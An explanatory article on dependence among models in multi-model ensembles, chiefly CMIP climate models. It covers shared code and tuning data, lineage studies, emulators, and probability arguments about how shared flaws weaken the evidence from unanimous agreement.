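# Shared assumptions and dependence among models in multi-model ensembles, from climate projections to AI risk estimates

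## What is a multi-model ensemble, and what is its spread taken to show?

A multi-model ensemble is a set of different models run on the same question so that researchers can compare or combine the results. The best-known examples come from climate science, where research groups around the world each use their own model to simulate the same period of history and the same possible futures. Other fields use ensembles too. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, a 2009 manuscript by Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, cites cases from health, agriculture and seasonal forecasting in which a combination of several models did better than a single one.

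People tend to be more confident where the models in an ensemble agree, and to treat the width of their spread as the size of the remaining doubt. They can read any collection of estimates this way, including published estimates of risk from artificial intelligence. Whether this reading is sound depends a good deal on where the models came from.

### How a climate model works

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. It divides them into a three-dimensional grid of boxes and solves equations for the movement of air, water and heat in short time steps. *What is a climate model?*, an explainer from Britain's National Centre for Atmospheric Science, puts the code of a typical model at 18,000 printed pages. The boxes are coarse, about 100 km across according to *How does a climate model work?*, an introduction from the French meteorology laboratory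 LMD.

Clouds are much smaller than that. A fair-weather cloud may be a kilometre wide, so thousands could fit side by side in a box for which the program stores one temperature and one humidity. Modellers therefore represent the clouds with a rule called a parameterization. Given the average conditions in the box, the rule sets how much vapour condenses, how much of the condensed water falls as rain, and how much of the rain evaporates on the way down.

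Physics does not determine a single correct rule for cloud. One group may let cloud appear once the average humidity of the box passes a threshold. Another may assume that some patches of the box are damper than others and count the share damp enough for cloud. Both rules are reasonable and contain numbers that nobody can measure directly, but they can respond differently when the planet warms. A rule that thins low cloud in warmer air lets in more sunlight, which adds to the warming. Parameterization accounts for much of the disagreement between predictions, according to an explainer from the publisher PLOS. According to *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the sixth assessment by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the largest single source of spread in how strongly the models warm is the physics of clouds and aerosols (fine airborne particles).

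After choosing the rules, modellers adjust the numbers inside them, a step called tuning. They keep each number within a range that physics and observation allow, then refine the set until the whole simulation matches a few targets. For the most recent complete generation of models, the main global target was the balance between the energy entering and leaving the top of the atmosphere. Groups reach that balance in different ways.

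Machine learning has not yet removed the need for these choices. Gavin (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, reported that physics-based models with machine-learned parameterizations are still mostly experimental. Some programs that imitate a whole weather model now forecast as well as the original or better, but they have no built-in response to carbon dioxide. When tested outside their training conditions, such as with a uniformly warmer ocean, they gave widely varying and mostly unreliable answers.

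### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the form

Suppose someone estimates how long a 60 km drive to the airport will take by dividing the distance by the speed. The speed could be anything from 60 to 100 km/h, so the estimate runs from 36 minutes to an hour. This range reflects parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers fed into a model whose form is taken as given. Now suppose the road crosses a river by ferry, and the queue takes half an hour. At 80 km/h the trip takes 75 minutes, which is outside the range because the formula leaves out the ferry. Studying speeds more carefully would not have helped. This is an example of structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the form of the model itself, meaning which processes, steps and links it contains.

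The driver could make up for leaving out the ferry by setting the speed to 48 km/h, which gives exactly 75 minutes. The model would then match the recorded trip, but for a 120 km journey with the same ferry it would predict two and a half hours when the true time is two. Climate modellers run the same risk when they tune a model to the present climate and then use it for a warmer one.

Knutti and colleagues call uncertainty structural when no set of parameters will bring a model into perfect agreement with observations, because some processes are missing or only approximate. They list ignorance of how a process works, such as how aerosols affect cloud formation, separately. In the broader sense of the term, this ignorance is also structural uncertainty, since it too leaves the form of the model in doubt.

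### Three kinds of ensemble

Climate scientists build ensembles in three ways, and each varies a different thing.

An initial-condition ensemble is a set of runs of one model, in one fixed configuration, from slightly different starting states. The climate system is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow into different sequences of warm and cold years. The spread among the runs reflects natural variability, so it would remain even if the model were perfect.

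A perturbed-parameter ensemble also uses one model, but scientists vary the numbers inside its parameterizations across their plausible ranges. The project climateprediction.net has produced tens of thousands of such variants. Their spread measures parameter uncertainty for that model. Knutti and colleagues point out that all the variants share the structure of a single model. Changing parameter values cannot add a process that the model omits. The IPCC cautions that the resulting uncertainty may well be an underestimate.

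Only the multi-model ensemble varies the form of the model. Different groups use different grids and parameterizations, and sometimes include different processes, so comparing their results tests how much those choices matter. The comparison can test only the choices on which the groups differ, so if every group leaves out the same process, it will not reveal the omission.

### CMIP, an ensemble of opportunity

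Most of the climate ensembles that matter for policy come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP, which began in the mid-1990s and collects runs from climate models in numbered phases. CMIP sets common experiments so that differences in the results come from the models rather than the setup. Each model in the sixth phase, CMIP6, had to complete a control run with conditions fixed at 1850, a simulation of 1850 to 2014, a run with carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year, a run with carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, and an atmosphere-only run. Groups could then add experiments on special topics, including future emissions scenarios.

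The sudden quadrupling lets researchers estimate a model's equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming after a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, once the climate has settled. It is far from a full description of future climate, but scientists commonly use it to summarize how strongly a model, or the real planet, responds. The IPCC's best estimate for the planet is 3 °C (Somerville, 2025, *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC*). Individual models differ widely, ranging from 2.1 to 4.4 °C in CMIP3, the phase behind the IPCC's 2007 report. Of the 29 CMIP6 groups that described their tuning, 25 told CMIP that they do not tune for climate sensitivity, so in most models it results from the rest of the program, including the cloud rules.

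CMIP has grown from 11 modelling centres in its first phase to 28 in its sixth. A centre can submit several versions of its model, so CMIP6 officially held more than 100 models. In *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expect more than 30 centres to take part in the seventh phase. The first CMIP7 results are now coming in. In November 2026 the European modelling project EERIE held a session, announced in *All things CMIP7*, on data that groups had submitted or were about to submit.

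Nobody designed this collection as a sample. Centres choose to take part if they have the money, staff and interest, which is why climate scientists call CMIP an "ensemble of opportunity", a name that Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues call optimistic in a 2019 review. Most centres also send only the version they consider best, so the ensemble is a set of best guesses, and nobody has searched for the most extreme model that the evidence still allows.

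The spread of an ensemble can change with the set of models included, even when nothing new has been learned about the climate. Knutti and colleagues found that in CMIP3 the warming projected for 2100 seemed more uncertain under two lower-emission scenarios than under the high-emission one, although uncertainty should grow roughly in step with warming. This happened because fewer models had run the high-emission scenario. When the comparison kept only the models that had run all three, the ranges for the lower-emission scenarios shrank considerably.

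The planners of CMIP7 considered choosing models in advance, in part to save computing time, and decided against it. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, argue that no one can tell before the simulations are run which models will add something new. Similarity between models' components is a poor guide on its own. The American model CESM2 and the Norwegian model NorESM2 have very similar atmospheric components, yet CESM2 had one of the highest climate sensitivities in CMIP6, at 5.2 °C, and a version of NorESM2 had one of the lowest, at 2.5 °C.

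### Two inferences from an ensemble

Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, distinguish two things researchers hope to get from a set of models. The first is robustness. If every model shows land warming faster than ocean, even though the modelling groups made different choices about clouds, soils and sea ice, the result probably does not depend on any one of those choices. The second, which they call more ambitious, is probability. If two thirds of the models put a quantity within a certain range, researchers would like to conclude that the real value has about a two-in-three chance of lying there, given the emissions scenario.

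Agreement among models shows robustness only if the models differ in the respects that could have changed the answer. Treating their spread as a probability also requires the models to cover the possibilities in the right proportions, without many near-duplicates in one part of the range or a gap where nobody built a model. The way CMIP recruits models does not ensure this.

Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, use an extreme case to show how both inferences can fail. Roughly 30 models had contributed to the CMIP phases they considered. If scientists instead ran one model 30 times on the same scenario, they would get the same answer each time, whether the model was good or bad, so the repeats would add no information about its quality. Agreement would be perfect and the spread would be zero, but the real climate would almost certainly lie outside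 the range. Runs with slightly different starting states would scatter a little, but only by as much as natural variability allows.

The actual ensemble lies somewhere between 30 copies of one model and 30 models with nothing in common, because groups borrow code, methods and theories from one another. Some of this overlap is harmless or even welcome, since every group uses the same laws of fluid motion and the models should agree where the physics is well established. Shared error is harmful because it puts all the models off in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it and the spread does not show it.

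### Risk decompositions and templates

Shared error does not require any computer code. Consider a risk decomposition, which is a risk estimate that an analyst makes by splitting a harm into steps or factors, estimating each one, and multiplying. Suppose an insurer wants the yearly chance that a flood ruins the stock in a riverside warehouse. The analyst writes down three steps:

- the river rises above the danger level during the year (10%);
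- the flood barrier fails, given that the river has risen (50%);
- the water reaches the stock, given that the barrier has failed (40%).

The product is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 2% a year. Multiplying is valid because each probability after the first is conditional on the steps before it. An analyst can also multiply by the number of attempts per year or the loss per event, which gives an expected number of incidents or an expected loss.

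Two more analysts use the same three steps with their own numbers. The fixed list of steps that all three analysts share is called a template. One of the new analysts chooses 5%, 60% and 50%, and gets 1.5%. The other chooses 20%, 25% and 50%, and gets 2.5%. Because the three results are close, the insurer might conclude that the risk is about 2%, give or take half a percentage point.

But the warehouse also has old plumbing, and a burst pipe alone would ruin the stock in 3% of years. The true risk is then about 5%, twice the highest estimate. The estimates could also be too high. If the pipes are sound but staff manage to move the stock upstairs in half of all floods, each of the three figures is twice what it should be. The analysts disagreed about the numbers but all assumed the same steps, so the spread of their estimates reflects only parameter uncertainty, not structural uncertainty.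 The set looks like a multi-model ensemble because it has three authors and three answers, but it is closer to a perturbed-parameter ensemble, which is one model run with different settings.

The models in real ensembles are rarely as closely related as the three warehouse estimates or the 30 copies of one climate model, but they are usually related to some degree. How far can we still infer robustness from their agreement and probability from their spread?

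## What do climate models share with one another?

Modelling groups share program code, the observations they use to tune and check their models, and the ideas behind the equations. Any of these can give several models the same error. Shared code can be easier to trace than shared ideas, because a model's documentation will usually name the ocean program it uses but may not mention an assumption about clouds that every group makes.

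### Code, data and ideas

Climate models use separate programs to simulate the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice, and a modelling group can take any of these programs from another group. It can also copy a whole model, rename it and develop it further. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023) report in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread* that five CMIP6 models from Britain, South Korea and Australia ran the same version of the UK Met Office's atmosphere program: UKESM1, KACE, ACCESS-CM2 and two versions of HadGEM3. The names give little indication that these models are related.

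Groups also tune and evaluate their models against many of the same observations. One widely used source is CERES, a satellite record from which researchers can work out how much sunlight clouds block. Merrifield and colleagues use it to evaluate both CMIP5 and CMIP6 models. If groups tune their models to a record that contains an error, the models all take on that error and look accurate when checked against the same record.

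Climate models can also share inputs. Nearly all the CMIP6 scenario runs used a single set of future carbon dioxide concentrations, which came from one simple climate model. Any error in that model's estimate of how much carbon the land and ocean absorb affected all of these runs, and the spread among them does not reflect this uncertainty. For CMIP7, planners have proposed runs in which each model calculates the concentration from emissions.

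Shared ideas are the hardest to trace, because two models can use the same idea without sharing any code. A group can read about another group's scheme in a journal and write its own program for it. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian climate service, counts this as a form of code sharing, alongside direct exchange. Sharing the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion is harmless, but groups can also share approximations that observations do not determine, such as the rules for clouds.

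### Tracing lineage from output

If two models share important parts, their simulated climates should look alike. Masson and Knutti (2011) used this idea in *Climate model genealogy* to look for related models. They compared control runs, where conditions stay fixed and any differences between the simulated climates come from the models themselves. They calculated the distance between each pair of models from how surface temperature or precipitation varied across the globe and over time. They then used hierarchical clustering to turn these distances into a family tree.

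Suppose models A and B are 0.2 apart, C and D are 0.4 apart, and every other pair is about 0.9 apart. The procedure first joins the closest pair, A and B, and treats them as one unit. It recalculates the distance from that unit to each remaining model, for instance by averaging, and again joins the closest pair, now C and D. Finally, it joins the two pairs at about 0.9. The result is a tree in which similar models join near the bottom and dissimilar ones near the top. Cutting the tree at 0.5 gives two families and cutting it at 0.3 gives three, so the number of families depends on where the researcher chooses to cut.

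Masson and Knutti clustered climate models using only their simulated climates, without information about who had built them. They found strong similarities between models from the same institution, between models that used versions of the same atmosphere program, and between successive versions of one model. This match with known relationships is good evidence that shared code affects the results.

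Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) extended the analysis to CMIP5. They found that the new models agreed better with observations than the CMIP3 models and that the worst-performing models were gone. But most of the new models were closely related to their predecessors, and some also shared ideas and code with other models. So when CMIP3 and CMIP5 agree, CMIP5 does not independently confirm the CMIP3 result.

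Merrifield and colleagues have since refined the measure of distance. They average each model's surface air temperature and sea-level pressure over 1905–2005, which smooths out most natural variability, and exclude regions where the models hardly differ or where repeated runs of one model scatter widely. For each pair of runs, they calculate the root-mean-square difference across the remaining regions, divide it by the ensemble's average difference, and take the mean of the temperature and pressure results, so a distance of 1 is typical for the ensemble. If two models differ by 1.2 °C where the average is 2.4 °C, and by 1.8 hPa where the average is 3 hPa, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.6 and the distance is 0.55.

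Repeated runs of a single model, started from different states, were about 0.05 apart. Merrifield and colleagues count several models as a family if they are all closer to one another than to any outsider and each has a median distance to the others below 0.56. They chose that threshold by hand, to keep most of CMIP6 from merging into a single family, and then compared the resulting families with the models' documentation. The 37 model names they examined from CMIP6 fell into 19 groups, and the 29 from CMIP5 fell into 20.

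The five models with the same Met Office atmosphere did form a family. Merrifield and colleagues had expected Australia's ACCESS-ESM1-5 to join them, but it did not, probably because it uses an older Met Office atmosphere from the CMIP5 period. Documented code sharing did not always match similarity in output. The Japanese models MIROC6 and MIROC-ES2L share an atmosphere program, but their outputs were further apart than those of most pairs that counted as independent. Three models from the French centre CNRM grouped with one from IPSL, another French centre, although the two centres' models use different atmosphere programs. The cause could be closer collaboration between the centres after CMIP5, or similar ocean components.

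Comparing only the output of models can miss a shared component, and it can also link models for reasons that remain unclear. Two models may look alike because both come close to the real climate. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, cite a test by Remmers and colleagues with hydrological models, which simulate the movement of water on land. Remmers and colleagues built the models from interchangeable parts, so they knew exactly which ones were related, but they could not recover the complete family tree from the output.

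### Tracing lineage from documents

Boé (2018), in *Interdependency in Multimodel Climate Projections*, counted how many of the four main components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) each pair of models shared, then compared their results for average climate and future change. The more components two models shared, the closer their results were, globally and regionally, and even one shared component generally made a visible difference. The data were not sufficient to show that any one component mattered more than the others.

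It is sometimes hard to tell whether two models use the same component. Boé went by version numbers and ignored differences in the minor number, so CLM4 and CLM4.5, two versions of a land program, counted as the same. Abramowitz and colleagues doubt that all centres number their versions consistently. One centre might rewrite half a program and call it a minor update, while another gives a small change a new major number. Such mistakes would probably weaken the relationship Boé found rather than create it, so I expect the true effect of a shared component to be at least as strong as the one Boé measured.

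Kuma and colleagues tried to reconstruct the full ancestry of climate models. Few modelling centres publish their source code, so the researchers relied on scientific papers, CMIP's records and the centres' websites. For each model, they identified the earlier model from which it had inherited all or part of its atmosphere code, then followed these links back to the oldest ancestor. Models with the same oldest ancestor form a family. They focused on the atmosphere because the treatment of clouds accounts for most of the difference in climate sensitivity between models. A family tree based on the ocean components might look different.

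In a January 2023 version of their study, Kuma and colleagues covered 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6, and identified 12 main families. Their December 2022 manuscript lists 14, several of them very small. The count also depends on whether the two largest families are treated as one. CCM, which comes from the American Community Climate Model, and the family from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) both go back to an early ECMWF model. Kuma and colleagues count them separately because the lines split in the 1980s and each is now large and varied.

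### Where the new names came from

Merrifield and colleagues count about 40 uniquely named models in CMIP5 and more than 60 in CMIP6. Part of the increase comes from centres that submit several versions of one model under different names, perhaps with a finer grid or an extra component. EC-Earth3-Veg, for example, is EC-Earth3 with vegetation that responds to the climate, and Merrifield and colleagues could not distinguish the two using their measure of distance between models. The rest of the increase comes from new centres, some of which run a version of an existing model because they lack the resources to write their own.

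The supplement to the 2022 manuscript by Kuma and colleagues shows which model families grew. Its totals are higher than the number of model names because each configuration or resolution of a model is a separate entry.

| Family | Origin | CMIP3 | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCM | US, Community Climate Model | 3 | 17 | 32 |
| ECMWF | European weather centre | 5 | 9 | 27 |
| HadAM | UK Met Office Hadley Centre | 2 | 7 | 12 |
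| UCLA GCM | University of California, Los Angeles | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| GFDL | US government laboratory | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Nine smaller families | | 8 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | | 24 | 65 | 103 |

The three largest families in each phase made up 50% of the entries in CMIP3, 52% in CMIP5 and about 70% in CMIP6. CCM and ECMWF share an ancestor, and if counted as one family they would make up 57% of CMIP6. CMIP6 has 38 more entries than CMIP5, and CCM, ECMWF and HadAM account for all of the net increase.

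Twelve institutes had entries in CMIP6 but in neither of the earlier phases. Only one of them, the University of Arizona, brought in a family that CMIP had not included before. Some older families disappeared. The Australian research agency CSIRO had its own family, with two entries in each of CMIP3 and CMIP5 but none in CMIP6, where both Australian models use Met Office atmospheres. The number of families with at least one entry fell from 13 in CMIP5 to 12 in CMIP6, even though CMIP6 had many more entries.

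Access to code explains much of this pattern. Anyone can download the CCM family's source code, and centres across Europe hold licences for ECMWF's. The code for the Canadian, Russian and IPSL models is private, and hardly anyone outside their home centres uses it. A large family therefore does not necessarily mean that other scientists judged its code to be the best.

### Do relatives behave alike?

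Models in some families behave alike. Kuma and colleagues compared the families' climate feedbacks, which are responses to warming that strengthen or weaken it. For example, melting snow exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. The six CMIP6 models in the HadAM family had very similar feedbacks, and all six were more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the ensemble average. All five models in the UCLA family were less sensitive than average.

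The two biggest families, with 17 CCM models and 14 ECMWF models in the comparison, were much more varied, and their sensitivities spread widely and fairly evenly around the average. Models within each family still resembled one another in the feedback from clouds reflecting sunlight, which was mostly above average in the CCM models and consistently below average in the ECMWF models. Smaller families had too few members to judge.

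Models that share components can still behave differently, partly because of tuning. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium explains that each group adjusts the parameters of a shared component so that it works well with the rest of its own model. CESM2 and NorESM2 have similar atmospheres but very different climate sensitivities. Both belong to the CCM family, and Merrifield and colleagues' measure also groups them together. That measure compares average twentieth-century climate, and two models can be similar in that respect yet respond very differently to carbon dioxide.

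This is consistent with Boé's result. Models that share a component are more similar on average, but the tendency is too weak to predict one model's sensitivity from that of a related model. Family membership is therefore only a rough guide for giving related models less weight.

### Lineage in CMIP7

New CMIP7 rules should make model lineage easier to trace. Under CMIP's *Essential Model Documentation EMD for community review* (2024), every centre must supply a standard description of its model and each component before publishing any data. The register for these descriptions can also record families. According to CMIP's *Component Families*, the entries "capture scientific lineage" by grouping versions of one code base, such as the ocean program NEMO. In April 2026 the register held 14 component families, and CMIP's *Earth System Model Families* listed 16 families of whole models.

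Both kinds of family entry are optional, so a centre can complete its description without listing any related models. The descriptions are also brief. They can show that two models use NEMO, but probably not how much each centre has changed it, and they do not give access to private code.

CMIP has also told centres to leave the institution out of a model's name, and institutions that run the same model must coordinate so that their files carry different labels. This should make it easier to recognize an unmodified model that several centres run. A centre that alters a copied model can presumably still give it a new name, as many did in CMIP6.

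### Emulators that learn from existing models

Machine learning allows a climate model to inherit errors from other models without sharing their code, so a genealogy based on code would miss the connection. An emulator is a program that learns to imitate a slower model from examples of its output. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) and *GCMagicc v1* (2026) both describe emulators that were trained on CMIP6 data and can generate simulated climates for impact studies with little computation. If the original models share an error, an emulator will tend to learn it too, and running the emulator many times would not reveal the error.

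An emulator's results can differ from those of the models it was trained on. For a scenario with intermediate emissions, median warming since 1850–1900 is 3.1 °C in the CMIP6 models and 2.7 °C in the GCMagicc ensemble, which matches the IPCC's assessment. Comparing only these global figures could hide the emulator's dependence on CMIP6.

Other machine-learning models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with its own forecasting model. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such models from six groups. Some step the weather forward in time, one generates separate snapshots, and Google's NeuralGCM combines learned parts with conventional equations. But the protocol required every group to train on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, and all but one kept to those years. It also barred carbon dioxide as an input,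 because a model could use the gas's steady rise to tell the date and memorize when particular events happened.

Most of the models underestimated the warming trend, and most were too cool over 2015–2024, the test period set by the protocol. The restrictions on training may be one cause, since they applied to all the groups, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of the shared data and the missing carbon dioxide. Henn and colleagues also scored the models against ERA5, so a model would not have lost marks for reproducing an error in ERA5. They acknowledge that observations poorly constrain ERA5's surface precipitation and some of its trends. The models' predictions diverge for a uniformly warmer ocean, which ERA5 does not contain, so their similarity over recent decades probably owed a good deal to their shared data.

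## What does it mean for models to be independent, and when does their agreement count as evidence?

Climate modellers borrow code, data and ideas from one another, so few of their models are independent in the everyday sense. Probability theory gives independence a stricter meaning, which makes it possible to work out how much agreement among models should change someone's mind.

### Independence in probability theory

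Two events A and B are independent if learning that B has happened does not change the probability of A. In symbols, P(A|B) = P(A), where P(A|B) is the probability of A given B. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities.

Models of the same climate should be statistically dependent, just as two thermometers outside the same window are. If one reads 25 °C, the other probably reads about 25 °C too, because both respond to the same air. Conditional independence is more useful than ordinary independence for weighing evidence, and Annan and Hargreaves put it at the centre of their account. A and B are conditionally independent given S if someone who already knows S learns nothing more about A from B, so that P(A|B and S) = P(A|S).

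Suppose two thermometers measure air that we know is at 25 °C. If each has only its own random faults, we learn nothing about the second thermometer's reading from a reading of 25.5 °C on the first. But if both hang on the same sunny wall, a reading of 28 °C on the first makes a high reading on the second much more likely, because the sun causes errors in both.

Conditional independence matters because it lets us combine the evidence from several models by multiplication. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds on a claim by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a climate model supports a claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Support from that model then doubles the odds. If ten such models are conditionally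 independent given whether the claim is true, their likelihood ratios multiply, so support from all ten raises the odds by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who initially gave the claim a 10% chance would then be more than 99% sure.

### How a shared flaw weakens unanimous agreement

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all the models share a flaw, perhaps a faulty rule for simulating clouds, that makes them all support the claim regardless of its truth. The flaw is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Without the flaw, the models behave as before.

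There are now two ways for n models to agree on the claim. The flaw may be present (probability 0.1), in which case they are certain to agree. Or it may be absent (probability 0.9), and they agree with probability 0.8ⁿ if the claim is true and 0.4ⁿ if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4ⁿ).

The likelihood ratio is 0.469 / 0.123, or about 3.8, for four agreeing models and 0.197 / 0.100, or about 2, for ten. Ten agreeing models therefore provide about as much evidence as a single model would without the flaw.

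| Agreeing models | Factor with no shared flaw | Factor with a 1% chance of a flaw | Factor with a 10% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 11.8 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The evidence for the claim weakens after the fourth model because further agreement increasingly suggests that the models share the flaw. If the claim is false, four sound models would rarely all support it, so the chance of a flaw after four supporting results is 81%. If the claim is true, sound models often agree, and the chance of a flaw is only 21%. A fifth model will therefore support the claim with probability 0.89 if the claim is false and 0.84 if it is true, so its support counts slightly against the claim. With enough models, the flaw explains the unanimity almost entirely and the factor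 approaches 1, the value at which agreement carries no information.

A single dissenting model can greatly strengthen the evidence for a claim. If this flaw makes every model support the claim, one dissent proves that the flaw is absent, and a nine-to-one split in favor multiplies the odds by about 171. If a flawed model supports the claim only 90% of the time, the same split multiplies the odds by about 7, while ten unanimous models multiply them by 3.8.

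In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) applied this kind of calculation to police line-ups. Drawing on experiments with eyewitnesses, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also allowed for a small chance that the police had run the line-up badly, in which case 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not. With a 1% chance of such bias and even prior odds, no number of unanimous witnesses could make guilt 95% certain. With a chance of only one in 10,000, the probability of guilt peaked at five unanimous witnesses, and ten gave less evidence of guilt than three. They connected this with a Talmudic rule under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant whom all its judges had found guilty.

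The probability does not always keep falling. Gunn and colleagues point out that if flawed tests are still slightly informative, it drops at first but eventually rises again as results accumulate. And if the flaw is more common when the claim is true, signs of the flaw are some evidence for the claim. For climate models, the greater difficulty is that nobody knows the chance of a flaw, and the table shows that whether this chance is 1% or 10% matters more than whether there are four models or ten.

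### Truth plus error, or one more draw

Most climate results are quantities, such as a number of degrees, and researchers have pictured how models relate to reality for these results in two ways.

In the "truth plus error" picture, each model's result is the true value plus its own error, and the errors average to zero. If each model is typically off by 1 °C, the average of four independent models is typically off by 0.5 °C, and the average of 100 by 0.1 °C. Annan and Hargreaves show that if 19 CMIP3 models were independent in this sense, their climate sensitivities would give a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 ± 0.3 °C for the real planet's sensitivity. Building more models would narrow the interval further, even if scientists learned nothing new about clouds.

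Climate models' errors are positively correlated, so where one model is too warm or too wet, others tend to be as well. The ensemble average is more accurate than most or all of the individual models, but a bias remains as more models are added. Gavin (2018) notes in *Model Independence Day* that the average stops improving after 10 or 15 models, but is more surprised that averaging helps at all.

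In the other picture, reality is one more draw from the distribution that produced the models. If you measured the heights of 20 people in a town to predict the height of a 21st, more measurements would give you a better estimate of the town's average, but the 21st person could still be unusually tall. Similarly, more models would give a better estimate of the distribution's centre and width, but reality could still lie anywhere within it.

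Averaging then helps only up to a point. If reality and all the models are independent draws from a distribution with a variance of 1, a model's error, which is its value minus reality's, has a variance of 2. The errors of any two models share reality's departure from the mean, which has a variance of 1, so their correlation is 1/2. The average of n models has an error variance of 1 + 1/n, which is 2 for one model, 1.1 for ten and 1.07 for fifteen, and never falls below 1. This levelling off is close to what Gavin describes.

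Positively correlated errors therefore do not by themselves show that modellers copied one another. In this picture, even models with nothing in common would have errors correlated at 0.5, because researchers measure all of them against the same reality.

Agreement among models is much stronger evidence under the truth-plus-error picture than under the picture in which reality is one more draw. Suppose all 20 models in an ensemble show more warming than some threshold. Real warming can be below the threshold only if it is lower than in every model. Under truth plus error, if each model is independently as likely to err high as low, the chance of that is about one in a million. If reality is one more draw, the chance is one in 21. Someone who wrongly assumes truth plus error can therefore be far too confident that warming will exceed the threshold.

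Abramowitz and colleagues argue that how correlated the errors of independent models should be depends on the quantity being compared. A perfect model could in principle match a climate average taken over a long, stable period, so they would expect independent models to have uncorrelated errors for such averages. No model could match the observed sequence of warm and cold years, because natural variability differs from one run to the next. The observed year-by-year record is better seen as one of many sequences that the same climate could have produced, and the expected correlation between independent models' errors is then 0.5.

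Annan and Hargreaves prefer the second picture for uncertainty about the models themselves, treating the ensemble as representing scientists' collective understanding of the climate. They call this more plausible but still optimistic, since near-duplicate models distort the distribution. It can also fail if all the modeling groups share a mistake, because reality may then lie outside the models' range. Researchers can check this for past climate by seeing where observations fall among the models, but they cannot check it directly for the future.

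### Dependence is relative to what a researcher knows

Annan and Hargreaves treat probabilities as descriptions of someone's beliefs, so two models can be independent for one researcher and dependent for another. The models are independent for a researcher if learning the output of one would not change the researcher's prediction of the other's. A researcher who does not know how to use the first output would keep the same prediction, which is why Annan and Hargreaves write that "ignorance implies independence".

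They illustrate this with two Japanese models, MIROC and MRI, which come from neighbouring institutes and have some common origins. Suppose a researcher has to guess which of several unlabelled model outputs is MIROC's. Without detailed knowledge, the best guess may be to give each the same probability. The researcher then sees another output, labelled as MRI's. A researcher who believes the two models are related will now give more probability to the unlabelled outputs that resemble MRI's. The models are independent for a researcher who sees no connection between them and so leaves the probabilities unchanged.

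Annan and Hargreaves tested whether knowing that two climate models came from the same institute helps to identify one model's output from the other's. They used 25 CMIP3 simulations, which included nine pairs from the same institute. For each pair, they ranked the 24 unlabelled outputs by their distance from the labelled one, nearest first, and gave them probabilities in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The correct output received an average probability of about 0.09, more than double the 0.04 from an even guess.

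The dependence was modest, however. For most pairs, a model's relative predicted its output slightly less accurately than the average of the whole ensemble did. The best prediction put 60% of the weight on the ensemble average and 40% on the relative, and reduced the error by about 10%.

This definition is precise and testable, but Annan and Hargreaves acknowledge that it does not involve observations of the real climate. Researchers can use it to identify models that are unusually close to one another within an ensemble, but not to detect an error that every model shares. Such an error gives no reason to expect one model's output to be closer to any particular other model's. Researchers who do not know that models are related still cannot safely count them as separate evidence. After reading the lineage studies, a researcher should judge many pairs dependent that had looked unrelated.

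### Where models ought to differ

Abramowitz and colleagues argue that independence between models is desirable only where the evidence leaves room for choice or where no model can represent a process exactly, as with clouds. Good models should agree on any process that observations have settled. Two models may therefore be independent for one question and dependent for another. For example, two models that share ocean code but use different rules for clouds might provide nearly separate evidence about low cloud but almost no separate evidence about ocean currents.

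It is hard to check directly whether models are independent. Researchers could compare how two models treat a poorly understood process, but there is no standard for how different the treatments should be. Comparing the effects on the simulated climate can also mislead, because a model may be insensitive to the process, or one treatment may look accurate only because it offsets an error elsewhere. Most researchers have therefore relied on shared ancestry or similar output, which are imperfect signs of dependence.

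Shared code ancestry can exaggerate how much models depend on each other, because the inherited code may cover only well-established physics or the groups may since have changed the parts that matter. It also doesn't capture ideas that groups share without sharing code.

Similar output is also an unreliable sign of dependence, because accurate models resemble one another. If two models are each within 1 °C of the observed temperature, they differ by at most 2 °C, however they were built. A method that discounts close pairs would penalize them for being accurate. Abramowitz and colleagues describe two models that sit close together on a map of model outputs. They look like near-duplicates, but if the observations lie between them, they seem to have reached the right answer from different sides.

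Models can also produce the same output through different mechanisms, and their agreement is most informative when they do. In the CMIP3 comparison, a model from the French centre CNRM and one from the American laboratory GFDL had unusually similar temperature patterns, though they were not obviously related. Annan and Hargreaves would not discount either one, because the resemblance might reflect something real about the climate.

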